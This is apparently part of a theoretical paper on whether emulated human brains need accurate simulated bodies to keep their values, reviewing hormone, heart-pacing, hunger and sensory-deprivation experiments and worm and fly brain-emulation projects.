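*Synchrony in neural and visceral systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers the most severe spinal injury, a complete break in the spinal cord at the top of the neck. The person loses touch, pain and position sense from the neck down but remains fully aware and can still feel emotions. The vagus nerve and the blood still carry signals from much of the body to the brain, so this case does not show what would happen to someone who lost every signal.

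The patients had also lived for decades with normal bodies. Heims and colleagues think autonomic failure in later life may leave social behaviour undamaged because people can fall back on well-established responses. A brain copied from an adult would have the same history, so the patients' earlier experience does little to weaken the comparison with emulation.

Time is a greater problem. Bermond's patients had lived with their injuries for nine years at most, and Hohmann's for up to 17. Under the safety proposal, emulated people might work for thousands of subjective years. If the as-if loop needs occasional correction from a real body, it could work well for a decade and then gradually become less accurate. The patient studies cover too few years after injury to rule this out.

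For an emulated person, a badly simulated hormone system could be worse than missing legs. A brain can learn to ignore a nerve that has stopped sending signals, but a faulty body model might keep sending plausible false ones, such as the chemistry of mild alarm when nothing is wrong. The person would have no obvious reason to distrust them.

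## Changing hormones, heartbeat, hunger and sensory input

Researchers can send false signals to a healthy brain. They can speed up an animal's heart, give someone a hormone, or take away ordinary sights and sounds, then see how much behaviour changes and whether it recovers. Nerve damage mostly removes signals, so these experiments come closer to what a faulty body model would do to an emulated person.

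### A racing heart

Anxiety makes the heart beat faster. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fast heartbeat can itself cause anxiety in mice. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle, then fitted the mice with vests that held a light over the chest. Flashes passed through the skin and drove the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second out of every two seconds. Control mice wore the same vests but lacked the protein.

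The mice did not seem to mind the racing heart itself. In a box where pacing switched on only on one side, 16 paced mice spent as much time on that side as 16 controls did. But in a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, the same paced mice spent less time in the exposed arms. In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever up to 50 times for water. Eight paced and eight unpaced mice worked equally fast while the lever was safe. When 10 percent of presses brought a mild shock instead of water, the controls carried on much as before, but the paced mice slowed down and three of the eight gave up. The controls became reluctant only when the risk rose to 30 percent.

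Pacing raised activity in the posterior insula, among other regions, so the researchers switched that area off. When shocks were possible, only one of six paced mice finished its 50 presses with the insula working, but all six finished with it silenced, though more slowly than when the lever was safe. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex made no difference. The groups were small and the experimenters knew which mice had which genes, but the effect appeared in several different tests.

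This is good evidence that a bodily signal can change what an animal is willing to do. It also makes the checking in premise 3 harder, because an emulated person with an over-excitable heart might seem normal until something was at stake.

Other results are more encouraging for emulation. Pacing at 660 beats per minute, within a mouse's normal range, had no effect, so the brain apparently tolerated an imposed rhythm at a normal speed. Silencing the insula in unpaced mice did not make them bolder, so in these tests a false signal from the heart changed behaviour much more than blocking the route heart signals usually take. Hsueh and colleagues also found no lasting change in anxiety or movement after pacing mice for an hour every other day for two weeks.

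### A single dose of testosterone

Early experiments seemed to support the common belief that testosterone makes men selfish and reckless. Several used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (2009) reports that men offered an average of $4.63 on testosterone and $5.08 on a placebo. Generosity, defined as a man's offer minus the smallest offer he would accept, was 27 percent lower on testosterone. *A Bayesian Modeling Approach to Examine the Role of Testosterone Administration* (2022) describes a trial in which 40 men took testosterone and a placebo at different times. Testosterone had a very large effect on risk-taking when the choices were framed positively, and a smaller effect in the opposite direction when they were framed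 negatively.

A much larger trial found none of this. Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, gave 500 men a testosterone nasal gel and another 500 a placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew who had received which. The dose raises testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80 percent. The men began a series of games and choices half an hour after the dose, when the level should have peaked.

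| Measure | Average difference on testosterone | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of $10 | 6 cents more | 9 cents less to 19 cents more |
| Gift to someone who cannot refuse it, out of $10 | 4 cents less | 30 cents less to 22 cents more |
| Money entrusted to another player, out of $10 | 8 cents more | 24 cents less to 39 cents more |
| Share of unfair offers refused | 1.5 percentage points more | 2.6 points less to 5.6 more |
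| Share choosing to compete for pay | 1.9 percentage points more | 4.1 points less to 7.9 more |

The 45-cent drop in offers found in the 2009 experiment lies far outside the interval in the first row. Testosterone also had no detectable effect on risk-taking, loss aversion, how much money men returned to someone who had trusted them, or how the cost of giving affected their donations to charity. The earlier studies that reported significant effects had 24 to 118 participants, and samples that small often produce false positives. Their doses and methods varied, so the new trial does not refute each one individually, but it is by far the best evidence available.

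This suggests that a body model could be off by more than half on a man's testosterone for a short time without much effect on how he treats strangers. Dreber and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to women, other doses or lasting changes.

### Oxytocin and trust

The evidence on oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and social bonding, is more contradictory. Most of it comes from the trust game, in which one player hands money to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to give back. In 2005, a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr reported that men who inhaled oxytocin handed over more. *Oxytocin and Trust* describes a later attempt by Fehr and others to repeat the result with 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some of the men sat at a table together before playing, as in the original experiment, while others never met. Oxytocin made no difference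 to those who had met. Among those who had not, it seemed to make men who were distrustful to begin with hand over more, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Two follow-up studies reached different answers. In *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, Kroll, Schruers and colleagues tested 211 people and combined the results with 321 from the earlier replication. Any general effect was too small for most laboratories to study, and they found no sign in their data that the effect depended on how trusting people were. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (2025; final version August 2026), Vogt, Bengart and colleagues recruited only distrustful men. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, the 359 men entrusted about 15 percent more on oxytocin than on a placebo. Adding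 219 distrustful men from earlier work raised the figure to almost 17 percent.

The two findings may be compatible, because a sample of ordinary people contains relatively few who are very distrustful. The second team stated its hypothesis in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss as luck. But the evidence for a selective effect comes largely from one group of collaborators, and it covers only men.

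If the effect is real, the same hormone does different things to different brains. An August 2026 report by Dolan, *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes another possible case, in which oxytocin increased donations by people who had suffered more adversity as children. A body model that worked well for one emulated person could therefore distort another's behaviour, even at the same dose. The distortion would probably be modest. The review *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (2026) concludes that drugs and hormones have small to moderate effects on empathy, which depend heavily on the situation and seldom last.

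### Hormone changes that last for months

An emulated person would live with a hormonal error for much longer than an afternoon. Long trials exist, but doctors designed them to test treatments for illness and rarely measured anything like honesty. In the Testosterone Trials, American researchers gave 790 men with low testosterone, aged 65 or over, either a testosterone gel or a placebo for a year. Testosterone moderately increased sexual desire and slightly improved mood, but didn't clearly increase energy.

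Sexual desire is a motive, so this result shows that a change in hormone levels can change what people want while it lasts. It is much weaker evidence about values, because the trials were not designed to test whether a man with more desire finds it harder to be faithful to his wife.

Small errors in thyroid hormone seem to matter little, at least in older people. A European trial gave either hormone tablets or a placebo to 737 older people with slightly underactive thyroids. After a year, the two groups had equally severe symptoms and were equally tired. Severe thyroid failure does far more harm, but no doctor could ethically leave it untreated for a year to study the effect on a patient's character. The long trials therefore cover only mild errors, so they don't show the effect of the large ones a crude body model might make.

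### Hunger

One experiment did impose a severe bodily change for months. In 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys put 36 healthy men at the University of Minnesota on about half their normal food for 24 weeks. He wanted to learn how to help famine victims after the war. The men lost roughly a quarter of their weight. They became irritable and withdrawn, lost interest in sex, and thought about food constantly. Some broke the diet in secret, and at least one stole food.

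The volunteers were conscientious objectors, who had refused on principle to fight in the Second World War, and most of them finished the experiment although they could have left. So hunger changed their moods and what they thought about, and drove a few to dishonesty, but most of them kept their commitment despite great hardship. The experiment had no comparison group of well-fed men living under the same restrictions, so the restrictions, rather than hunger, may have caused some of the misery.

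Recovery took months. Many of the men ate enormous amounts once they could eat freely, and their preoccupation with food continued after the shortage ended. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a motive that persisted after the signal behind it had begun to return to normal, although the men's bodies were still rebuilding lost tissue.

The evidence for a more famous claim, that hunger makes judges harsher, is much weaker. A 2011 analysis of 1,112 parole decisions by judges in Israel found that approvals fell from about 65 percent to almost none before each meal break, then jumped back afterwards. Critics soon pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come just before the break. Hungry judges may still be harsher than others, but these figures cannot show by how much.

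### Smiles, sentences and disgust

Quick laboratory experiments once provided much of the popular evidence that minds are embodied. Three well-known examples have now had large tests.

The first is the claim that smiling makes people happier. In the original experiment, people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces a kind of smile, than when they held it between their lips. Seventeen laboratories later repeated this with 1,894 people, and *Kinds of Replication* gives the average difference in their ratings as just 0.03. Supporters and critics of the idea then worked together on a new test, with 3,878 people in 19 countries (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022, *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*). Their main analysis used the 1,504 who followed the instructions and showed no sign of having guessed the purpose.

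Copying a photograph of a smiling actor raised people's happiness by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, compared with copying a neutral face. Moving particular facial muscles on instruction raised it by 0.40 points, but holding a pen in the mouth raised it by only 0.04, which could easily be chance. Across all the tasks, smiling had about the same effect as looking at mildly pleasant pictures, and it did not reduce anger or anxiety. The pen task may still have an effect in narrower circumstances. In *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* (2026), it led people to rate happy faces more positively but did not change their ratings of neutral or angry ones.

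So the evidence still supports facial feedback, but only as a small and brief effect on mood. An emulated person with a stiff virtual face might enjoy things slightly less, but nothing here suggests they would become less kind.

The second claim did worse. In the action-sentence compatibility effect, people who hear "Art handed you the pen" are supposed to respond faster when they must move their hand towards themselves, because understanding the sentence involves rehearsing the movement. In the original experiments, the effect was about 9 percent of the response time. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) tested one version in 18 laboratories and analysed data from 1,278 people. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the average among native English speakers was close to zero, give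 or take half a percent. Some psychologists still study the effect, though *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension* (2025) acknowledges that recent findings suggest it is unstable.

Morey and colleagues, who included the discoverers of the effect, caution that other evidence still links language to movement, such as brain imaging that shows activity in motor areas while people read. This poses little difficulty for emulation, because a good scan would copy the motor areas along with the rest of the brain.

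The claim about disgust is the most relevant to the safety proposal because it concerns moral judgement. Psychologists exposed people to foul smells, bitter drinks or revolting pictures and then asked how wrong various acts were. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind. Disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, but the effect fell to –0.01 when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The uncorrected effect was strongest for tastes and smells, but 11 teams later repeated a bitter-drink experiment on 1,137 people and found no reliable effect.

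Even where an effect appears, it may have little to do with disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people keep one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water while they judged offences. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely. In a second experiment, however, the vomit led to harsher punishments for offences against purity than for other offences, so disgust may matter for some kinds of judgement.

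Lasting sensitivity to disgust predicts moral views better than momentary disgust does. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people feel disgust and how wrong they consider various acts. That accounts for about 5 percent of the variation between people (0.23² ≈ 0.05), and it does not show that disgust causes the moral views. But if the trait is stored in the brain, a scan would copy it, and a brief foul smell would do little to change the judgements that go with it.

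### Sensory deprivation

The most drastic change to someone's sensory input is to remove nearly all of it. In the early 1950s, psychologists in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University paid 22 male students to lie on a comfortable bed for as long as they could bear it, with breaks only for meals and the toilet. The students wore goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that limited touch. A foam pillow and the hum of machinery masked most sounds.

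The pay was $20 a day, a good wage for a student at the time, but few stayed longer than two or three days. They slept a lot at first, then became restless and irritable and found it hard to think about anything for long. Many hallucinated. The researchers asked 14 students to describe what they saw. All reported at least simple effects such as dots or lines, and three saw whole scenes. One saw squirrels marching across a snowfield with sacks over their shoulders. When the students came out, some had headaches, felt confused or saw the room as distorted, but these problems generally passed within about a day.

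The researchers also played the students recorded talks arguing for the existence of ghosts and telepathy. The talks shifted the beliefs of isolated students more than those of a comparison group, and some students said that for days afterwards they were afraid of seeing ghosts. This result is more worrying than the squirrel evidence for premise 2, that the copy keeps its values. The operator of an emulation could control everything it sees and hears, and a bored, isolated emulation might be unusually easy to persuade.

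Expectation probably made some of the effects worse. In 1964 the psychologists Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe left 20 men alone for four hours in a well-lit room, with no sensory deprivation. Half of them had first met an experimenter in a white coat, signed a medical release form and seen a "panic button". These men had more of the symptoms associated with sensory deprivation than the others, who believed they were a comparison group.

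Later studies with gentler methods have often found that people enjoy having less sensory input. In flotation therapy, a person lies in warm, salty water in a dark, quiet room, usually for an hour. A 2018 study of 50 people with anxiety and stress-related disorders found that their anxiety fell by more than two standard deviations after a single session. The study had no comparison group, so some of that improvement may reflect the hope of feeling better or an hour's rest. A companion study found that people were more aware of their heartbeat and breathing while floating than while watching a film.

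All these experiments left signals from inside the body intact. The students at McGill lost patterns of light, sound and touch, but their hearts, guts and bloodstreams worked as usual. An emulated person would be more likely to have good sights and sounds but poor signals from the organs. The experiments are therefore a strong reason to give emulated people a varied virtual world, but they provide only weak evidence about what would happen to someone with no heartbeat.

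Speed would make an interruption more dangerous. If an emulated person ran a thousand times faster than life, the two days that most McGill students could tolerate would take

48 hours ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.9 minutes.

If a server fault froze the virtual world for a few minutes but left the brain model running, the emulated person would experience several days of isolation. The simple remedy is to pause the person whenever the world stops, but the makers would have to build this in from the start.

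### Passing states and lasting motives

Most of the changes in these experiments were temporary, ending when the signals returned to normal. This is consistent with causal dependence on the body. If a normal heart rate keeps a mouse from being needlessly timid, a simulated heart beating at a normal rate should do the same for an emulation that processes its signals correctly. The experiments cannot test constitutive dependence, because every subject had a living body throughout.

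There is little evidence for or against lasting change in motives. The starved men's preoccupation with food lasted for months, and higher testosterone sustained sexual desire for a year. Nobody has altered a bodily signal for ten years and then measured how honest or merciful people had become. A temporary state can also do harm, because a person who is frightened for one afternoon can give an order that nobody can take back.

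Small effects deserve more attention in emulated people than in ordinary ones, because there could be so many copies and the important decisions are rare. Suppose that willingness to do some terrible thing follows a bell curve, and that copies are willing enough to do it in one decision in a thousand. A fault in the body model then shifts the whole curve towards willingness by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little for even the thousand-man testosterone trial to rule out. The threshold for doing it is now 2.99 standard deviations above the average instead of 3.09, so the proportion of decisions beyond it rises from 0.10 to 0.14 percent. In a million such decisions, about 1,400 would be terrible instead of 1,000. Testers who compared the average behaviour of a few hundred copies before and after the fault would probably see no difference. These figures assume a bell curve, which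 extreme behaviour may not follow.

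## What emulating a worm has shown

Nobody can yet test how a faulty body model would affect an emulated person, but researchers have spent more than a decade trying to emulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, which should be the easiest case. It has some 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. If wiring were enough to produce behaviour, a model built from that diagram should crawl, turn and look for food as a worm does. So far, each model reproduces only a few of the worm's behaviours. A worm has no values in the human sense, but it has simple motives such as hunger, which depend partly on chemicals that the diagram leaves out. Emulating the worm is therefore a small test of premise 1, that a copy starts with the original's values.

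### What the wiring diagram contains

The 1986 diagram took 15 years to make. It records about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that it combines tissue from five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Researchers have since mapped about ten worms individually and found that some synapses differ even between genetically identical animals. A model based on the 1986 diagram therefore represents a generic worm at best. The safety proposal requires copying a particular individual, and nobody has yet done this for a worm.

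Like other connectomes, the diagram leaves out the strength of each connection, and it doesn't reliably show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. Direct electrical measurements are difficult because the experimenter has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and hold the animal still, and can record from only one or a few cells at a time. Modellers have had to guess most of these values or fit them to other data.

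### OpenWorm

OpenWorm, a largely volunteer project launched in 2011, aims to build a complete worm in software. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, explain how its two main programs work together. c302 calculates the voltage of each neuron and passes signals along the wiring diagram to the muscles, where they raise the level of calcium. Sibernetic represents the worm's body and the surrounding fluid or gel as many particles. It converts the calcium level in each muscle into a pulling force, then calculates how the particles move and the body bends. The modellers can then compare the simulated worm's changing outline with videos of real worms.

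In 2018, signals in the simulated worm travelled only from the neurons to the body. The modellers set the neurons' starting activity by hand, and nothing that happened to the body, such as bumping into something, could affect the neurons. Sarma and colleagues called the model's level of detail "inadequate for biological research", mainly because of ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour. Electrical recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's channels, so volunteers were estimating the others from similar channels in other species.

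The loop was still open in early 2026. In a February roadmap, OpenWorm (2026) describes a working model with 95 muscles, about 100,000 particles and 302 identical neurons, whose ion channels come from a model of muscle. The project reports that the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15 percent of a real worm's. But the run it describes lasts only 15 milliseconds, and a swimming worm takes about half a second per stroke. The software for automatically checking the movement is also broken.

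OpenWorm's *DD019* (2026) describes a plan to send sensation from the simulated body to the simulated nervous system, starting with the worm's response to a tap on its dish. A real worm begins to back away in less than a second. In the planned model, Sibernetic would measure how far the skin had stretched near each touch-sensitive neuron. The stretch would open channels in that neuron, and the resulting current would enter the circuit that switches the worm from crawling forwards to crawling backwards. At present, the sensory neurons receive either artificial currents or no input. The programmers also note in their code that the existing tap circuit "does not produce the correct behavior".

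Crawling also depends on feedback. Some of the worm's motor neurons have channels that respond when the body bends, so a bend in one part helps trigger a bend in the next. The wave that drives the worm forwards therefore travels partly through the body. OpenWorm's *DD023* (2026) proposes adding these stretch sensors, which should make the wave's length more stable.

For now, the virtual worm can move its body but cannot get hungry. The roadmap scheduled touch and stretch feedback, along with a first layer of chemical signalling, for December 2026. Working models of the gut and other organs come later, and chemical signals from the gut, skin and gonads belong to a phase that OpenWorm has not yet specified.

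OpenWorm's slow progress is only weak evidence that emulating a worm is impossible. In 2018 the project had no central funding, and the tools for measuring how worm neurons affect one another were new. The project does show that a good model of muscles and fluid cannot make up for poorly specified neurons.

### BAAIWorm

Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm in 2024. It joins a model of the worm's brain to a model of its body and surroundings so that each affects the other, as the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* explains. The brain model divides each neuron into many compartments that follow the cell's real shape, so a signal can change as it spreads through the cell. The team set the strength of the connections by repeatedly making small adjustments that brought the model's activity closer to recordings from real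 worms. OpenWorm plans to adopt this method and extend it to all 302 of the worm's neurons.

The soft, muscled body moves through a simulated three-dimensional space. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes a worm model with the same three parts, in which neural activity contracts muscles and the contractions move the body by calculated amounts. In BAAIWorm, each movement towards or away from food changes what the sensory neurons detect, which affects the next movement. The virtual worm approached the food along a zigzag path, as real worms do. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this an important initial success.

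The zigzag shows that a model based on the worm's wiring can steer realistically when it runs in a closed loop. But fitting the connection strengths is a form of gap-filling, which means using machine learning to supply parts of an emulation that nobody measured in the original. Many different sets of strengths might produce the same path. Researchers have even trained a model with a worm's wiring to make a simulated fly walk, so realistic movement is weak evidence that a model has the right internal causes.

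Zhao's team also altered the model's synapses and other parts of its structure to see how neural activity and movement changed. These tests are more informative than watching the intact model because they can show which parts the behaviour depends on. If the model still moved after most of its connections were removed, for example, the wiring would contribute little to its movement. But the tests show only what the model depends on, so to learn whether a real worm depends on the same things, someone has to make the same change in a living animal and compare the results.

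### Signals outside the wiring

A more direct way to check a wiring diagram is to activate one neuron and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this in the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons could be switched on with light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a brief pulse of light at one neuron and recorded the activity of the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms, or 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head.

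Activating the first neuron reliably affected the second in 1,310 pairs, about 6 percent of those tested. Neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to affect each other than neurons that were not, so the wiring diagram is informative. But many pairs with a direct synapse showed no effect, and some neurons responded strongly when the wiring implied they would barely respond.

To make a fair comparison, Randi and colleagues built a model from the wiring diagram that counted indirect routes as well as direct ones. Its predictions had an R² below zero, where 1 is perfect, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. They then chose the strength and sign of each wired connection that best fit the measurements, without adding new connections. The predictions improved but were still poor. This suggests that tuning a wiring diagram until the behaviour looks right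 may not produce a faithful emulation.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals away from synapses, and these drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a suitable receptor. Neurons store many of these chemicals, including neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules), in packets called dense-core vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that could not release the contents of these packets normally. The mutants had fewer working connections, and the wiring diagram predicted their signals better, though still not well.

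The neuron RID is a clear example. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet activating it caused strong responses in three types of neuron that it has no direct connection to. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses were weak or absent in the mutants. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only by such chemicals, and they expect the true number to be higher. Some of these signals took less than a second, so the chemicals do more than slowly adjust the activity that the wiring produces.

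These results have several caveats. The genetic changes made the worms sluggish, and the signals in their brains may also have been abnormal. The comparison with the wiring depended on assumptions about how neurons work, although the direct synapses that had no effect are a problem for the diagram under any assumptions. The mutants' signals were still hard to predict, so the missing chemicals explain only some of the mismatch. Randi and colleagues suggest that learning, the worm's current internal state and differences between animals may also contribute.

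Randi and colleagues nevertheless found that the atlas predicted which neurons would tend to be active together in other, unstimulated worms more accurately than either the synapse counts or the model based on them, although it was not built for this task. Measuring one neuron's effect on another captured chemical signals without the need to identify the chemicals.

### The neuropeptide network

In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) worked out which neurons could be exchanging these chemicals. They started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor pairs. In 461 of them, the peptide activated the receptor. They kept the pairs that worked at fairly low concentrations, then used gene activity data to find which neurons made each peptide and which had its receptor. They counted two neurons as connected if the first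 could make a peptide that the second could detect and their fibres ran close enough together.

Even with a strict limit on how far peptides can travel, the resulting peptide network contains 34 percent of all possible connections between neurons, compared with 2.5 percent for synapses. Only about 5 percent of the peptide connections join neurons that also share a chemical synapse. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) had already found that signals carried by monoamines, neuromodulators such as dopamine, also travel mostly outside the synaptic wiring.

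This map shows which connections are possible, but not when neurons release a peptide, how much they release or what it does to the receiving cell, so many of the connections may be weak or rarely active. The atlas is a useful check because it measured actual effects, but it covered only the head, and the worms were held still.

The peptide network is especially relevant to embodiment because it links the brain to parts of the body that seem isolated in the wiring diagram. The worm sucks in food with a muscular tube called the pharynx, which has its own small nervous system. In the wiring diagram, these neurons are almost cut off from the worm's other neurons, but in the peptide network every type of pharyngeal neuron gets at least 90 percent of its incoming connections from outside the pharynx, and several types send signals widely through the rest of the nervous system. A modeller with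 only the wiring diagram could easily conclude that feeding has little to do with the rest of the worm's behaviour.

The gut also releases peptides. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one, NLP-40, which can act within seconds and activates neurons that make the worm empty its gut. This is a very simple form of interoception, and a model would need both the gut that sends the signal and the receptors that detect it.

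### Hunger, sleep and turning

A worm's response to its surroundings depends on its internal state. Sometimes it roams, moving quickly with few turns, and sometimes it dwells, moving slowly and turning often. When its food disappears, it first searches nearby with sharp turns and then travels further. After a large meal it may lie still for a long time, and it has sleep-like periods when it moults or is under stress. The wiring presumably stays much the same through most of these changes. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues note that neuropeptides help control feeding, sleep and arousal throughout the animal kingdom.

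The amount of a peptide in the worm changes from moment to moment, but the pattern of receptors for it across neurons lasts longer and helps determine how the worm behaves whenever it is hungry. A similar pattern in a person might affect whether hunger or fear makes them cruel, so an emulation may need to copy it to preserve the person's values.

A 2026 experiment shows how much a single chemical can affect a worm's behaviour. Researchers at the Picower Institute recorded worms' brains while the animals moved freely, towards smells they liked and away from those they disliked, according to MIT News. The team tracked more than 100 of the worm's 302 neurons (Scientific Frontline, *With navigating nematodes, scientists map out how brains implement behaviors*, 2026). One type of neuron combined information about smell and movement, and its activity predicted which way the worm would turn. Another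 type released tyramine, the worm's equivalent of noradrenaline, which reorganised activity across the brain when the worm reversed. Worms without tyramine got stuck in reverse or failed to make the turn they had planned, according to Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*.

An older model suggests how such a chemical could change the body's influence. *The control structure of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (2017) combined the worm's muscles and part of its wiring with signals about how far its body was bent. The model could produce the worm's sharpest turns by temporarily weakening these signals. The paper speculates that neuromodulators do this in real worms. The tyramine experiment is consistent with that idea but didn't test it directly. If the idea is right, a model with perfect stretch sensors that left out neuromodulation would still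 turn badly, because its brain would give the sensors' signals the wrong weight.

### Missing body or missing brain data

A worm model may fail because its model of the brain is incomplete, though people sometimes conclude that a brain cannot work without a body. We can distinguish these explanations fairly well using the signal atlas, because Randi and colleagues held the worms still while measuring them. The neurons could not have been responding to the consequences of crawling, yet predictions of their signals from the wiring diagram were still poor. Adding a moving body to the model would not have corrected them. The worms still had guts and other organs, so chemicals from the rest of the body may have had some effect.

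The loss of turning in worms without tyramine is also mainly due to brain chemistry, since the worms had normal muscles and the missing chemical comes from a neuron. OpenWorm's lack of response to a tap is due to both its body model and its brain model. It has no route from the skin to the neurons, and its tap circuit would not work properly even if it had one. The missing stretch feedback is the clearest failure of the body model, and engineers could repair it with simulated sensors.

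Sometimes the two kinds of failure cannot be told apart, because the same circuit depends on both the body and chemical signals. Certain neurons in the worm sense how far the middle of its body is bent and release dopamine. The dopamine affects a second type of neuron, which releases a neuropeptide that adjusts how far the head bends. If a model left out either the body's bending or the neuropeptide, the virtual worm's head would move wrongly, and someone watching it could not tell which was missing.

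Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which Simeon and others trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks had no body and were simulations rather than emulations. The best of them could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds, without information about what the worm was sensing or doing. Predictions over longer periods were poor. The lack of a body may be one reason, but the recordings also covered only some of each worm's neurons.

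*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, keeps closer to the biology. It models only a small part of the brain, a core of neurons that help to choose between moving forwards and backwards. The researchers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the effects with those in the signal atlas, which is a more demanding test than checking whether a virtual worm moves realistically. Without stimulation, the neurons for forward movement settled at higher activity than those for reversing, so the model had a built-in bias towards going forwards.

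Recent work has improved the data more than it has improved models of whole worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, nobody had published recordings covering 90 percent of a worm's neurons at once, and most models of any animal still left out neuromodulators. A decisive experiment would take a model with good brain data, including the peptides, and compare its behaviour with and without signals from the body, but nobody has yet built a worm model complete enough for that.

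Chemicals that drift between neurons may matter less in people than in worms. Randi and colleagues point out that the worm's small size makes this signalling unusually effective, and that larger brains might limit its speed and reach. But human neurons also make neuropeptides, and the human genome has about as many genes for peptide receptors as the worm's. Getting the data from a human would also be harder. Biologists could combine measurements from many worms because every hermaphrodite has the same 302 identifiable neurons. Human neurons do not match up one for one between people, so anyone copying a person would have to find the receptors in that person's own brain.

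## What emulating a fly has shown

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, more than 400 times as many as a worm has in its whole nervous system, and flies can learn, navigate and court. By October 2024 biologists had mapped the synapses of one adult fly's brain. By 2026 they had also mapped brains together with the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers have run a model of the fly's brain with and without a body, so the fly offers a fairly direct test of how much of the body an emulation needs. The results also bear on premise 1, that a copy starts with the original's values, because even a fly has preferences, such as liking sugar and avoiding bitter food.

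### A brain model without a body

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the brain map into a running model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million connections. They treated every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, one of the simplest biologically plausible models. Input raises the neuron's voltage, which leaks away again unless more input arrives. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. Three rules describe this:

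dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

g → g + w, each time a neuron upstream fires

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the push from recent input, which fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. T, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds to g. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, drops back to −52 and does not respond to any input for 2.2 milliseconds. Its pulse takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next neurons.

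The weight w of a connection depends on the map:

w = ± 0.275 millivolts × number of synapses

The sign is positive if the upstream neuron excites its neighbours and negative if it inhibits them. By these rules, a single pulse would have to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so a neuron normally fires only when several pulses arrive close together.

Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that a strong taste of sugar would make a neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's retractable mouthpart. They took the other values from earlier research and used software to predict from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons.

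It is therefore no surprise that sugar activated MN9 in the model, but the result also depended on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation that used the real connection weights, but in only one of 100 when the researchers shuffled the weights at random.

### Predictions about feeding and grooming

The circuit that extends the proboscis lies entirely within the brain, from the taste signals to the motor neurons, so the researchers could study it without a nerve cord. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate the motor neuron MN9. Sugar on one side of the model fly activated the opposite MN9 more strongly than the one on the same side, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards food.

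The model made a less obvious prediction about a group of taste neurons that respond to low levels of salt, among other things. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food, but in the model they inhibited MN9, though not enough to cancel out a strong taste of sugar. Shiu and colleagues tested this by using light to activate the same neurons in living flies. The flies became less likely to reach for weak sugar water but still reached for strong sugar water, as the model had predicted.

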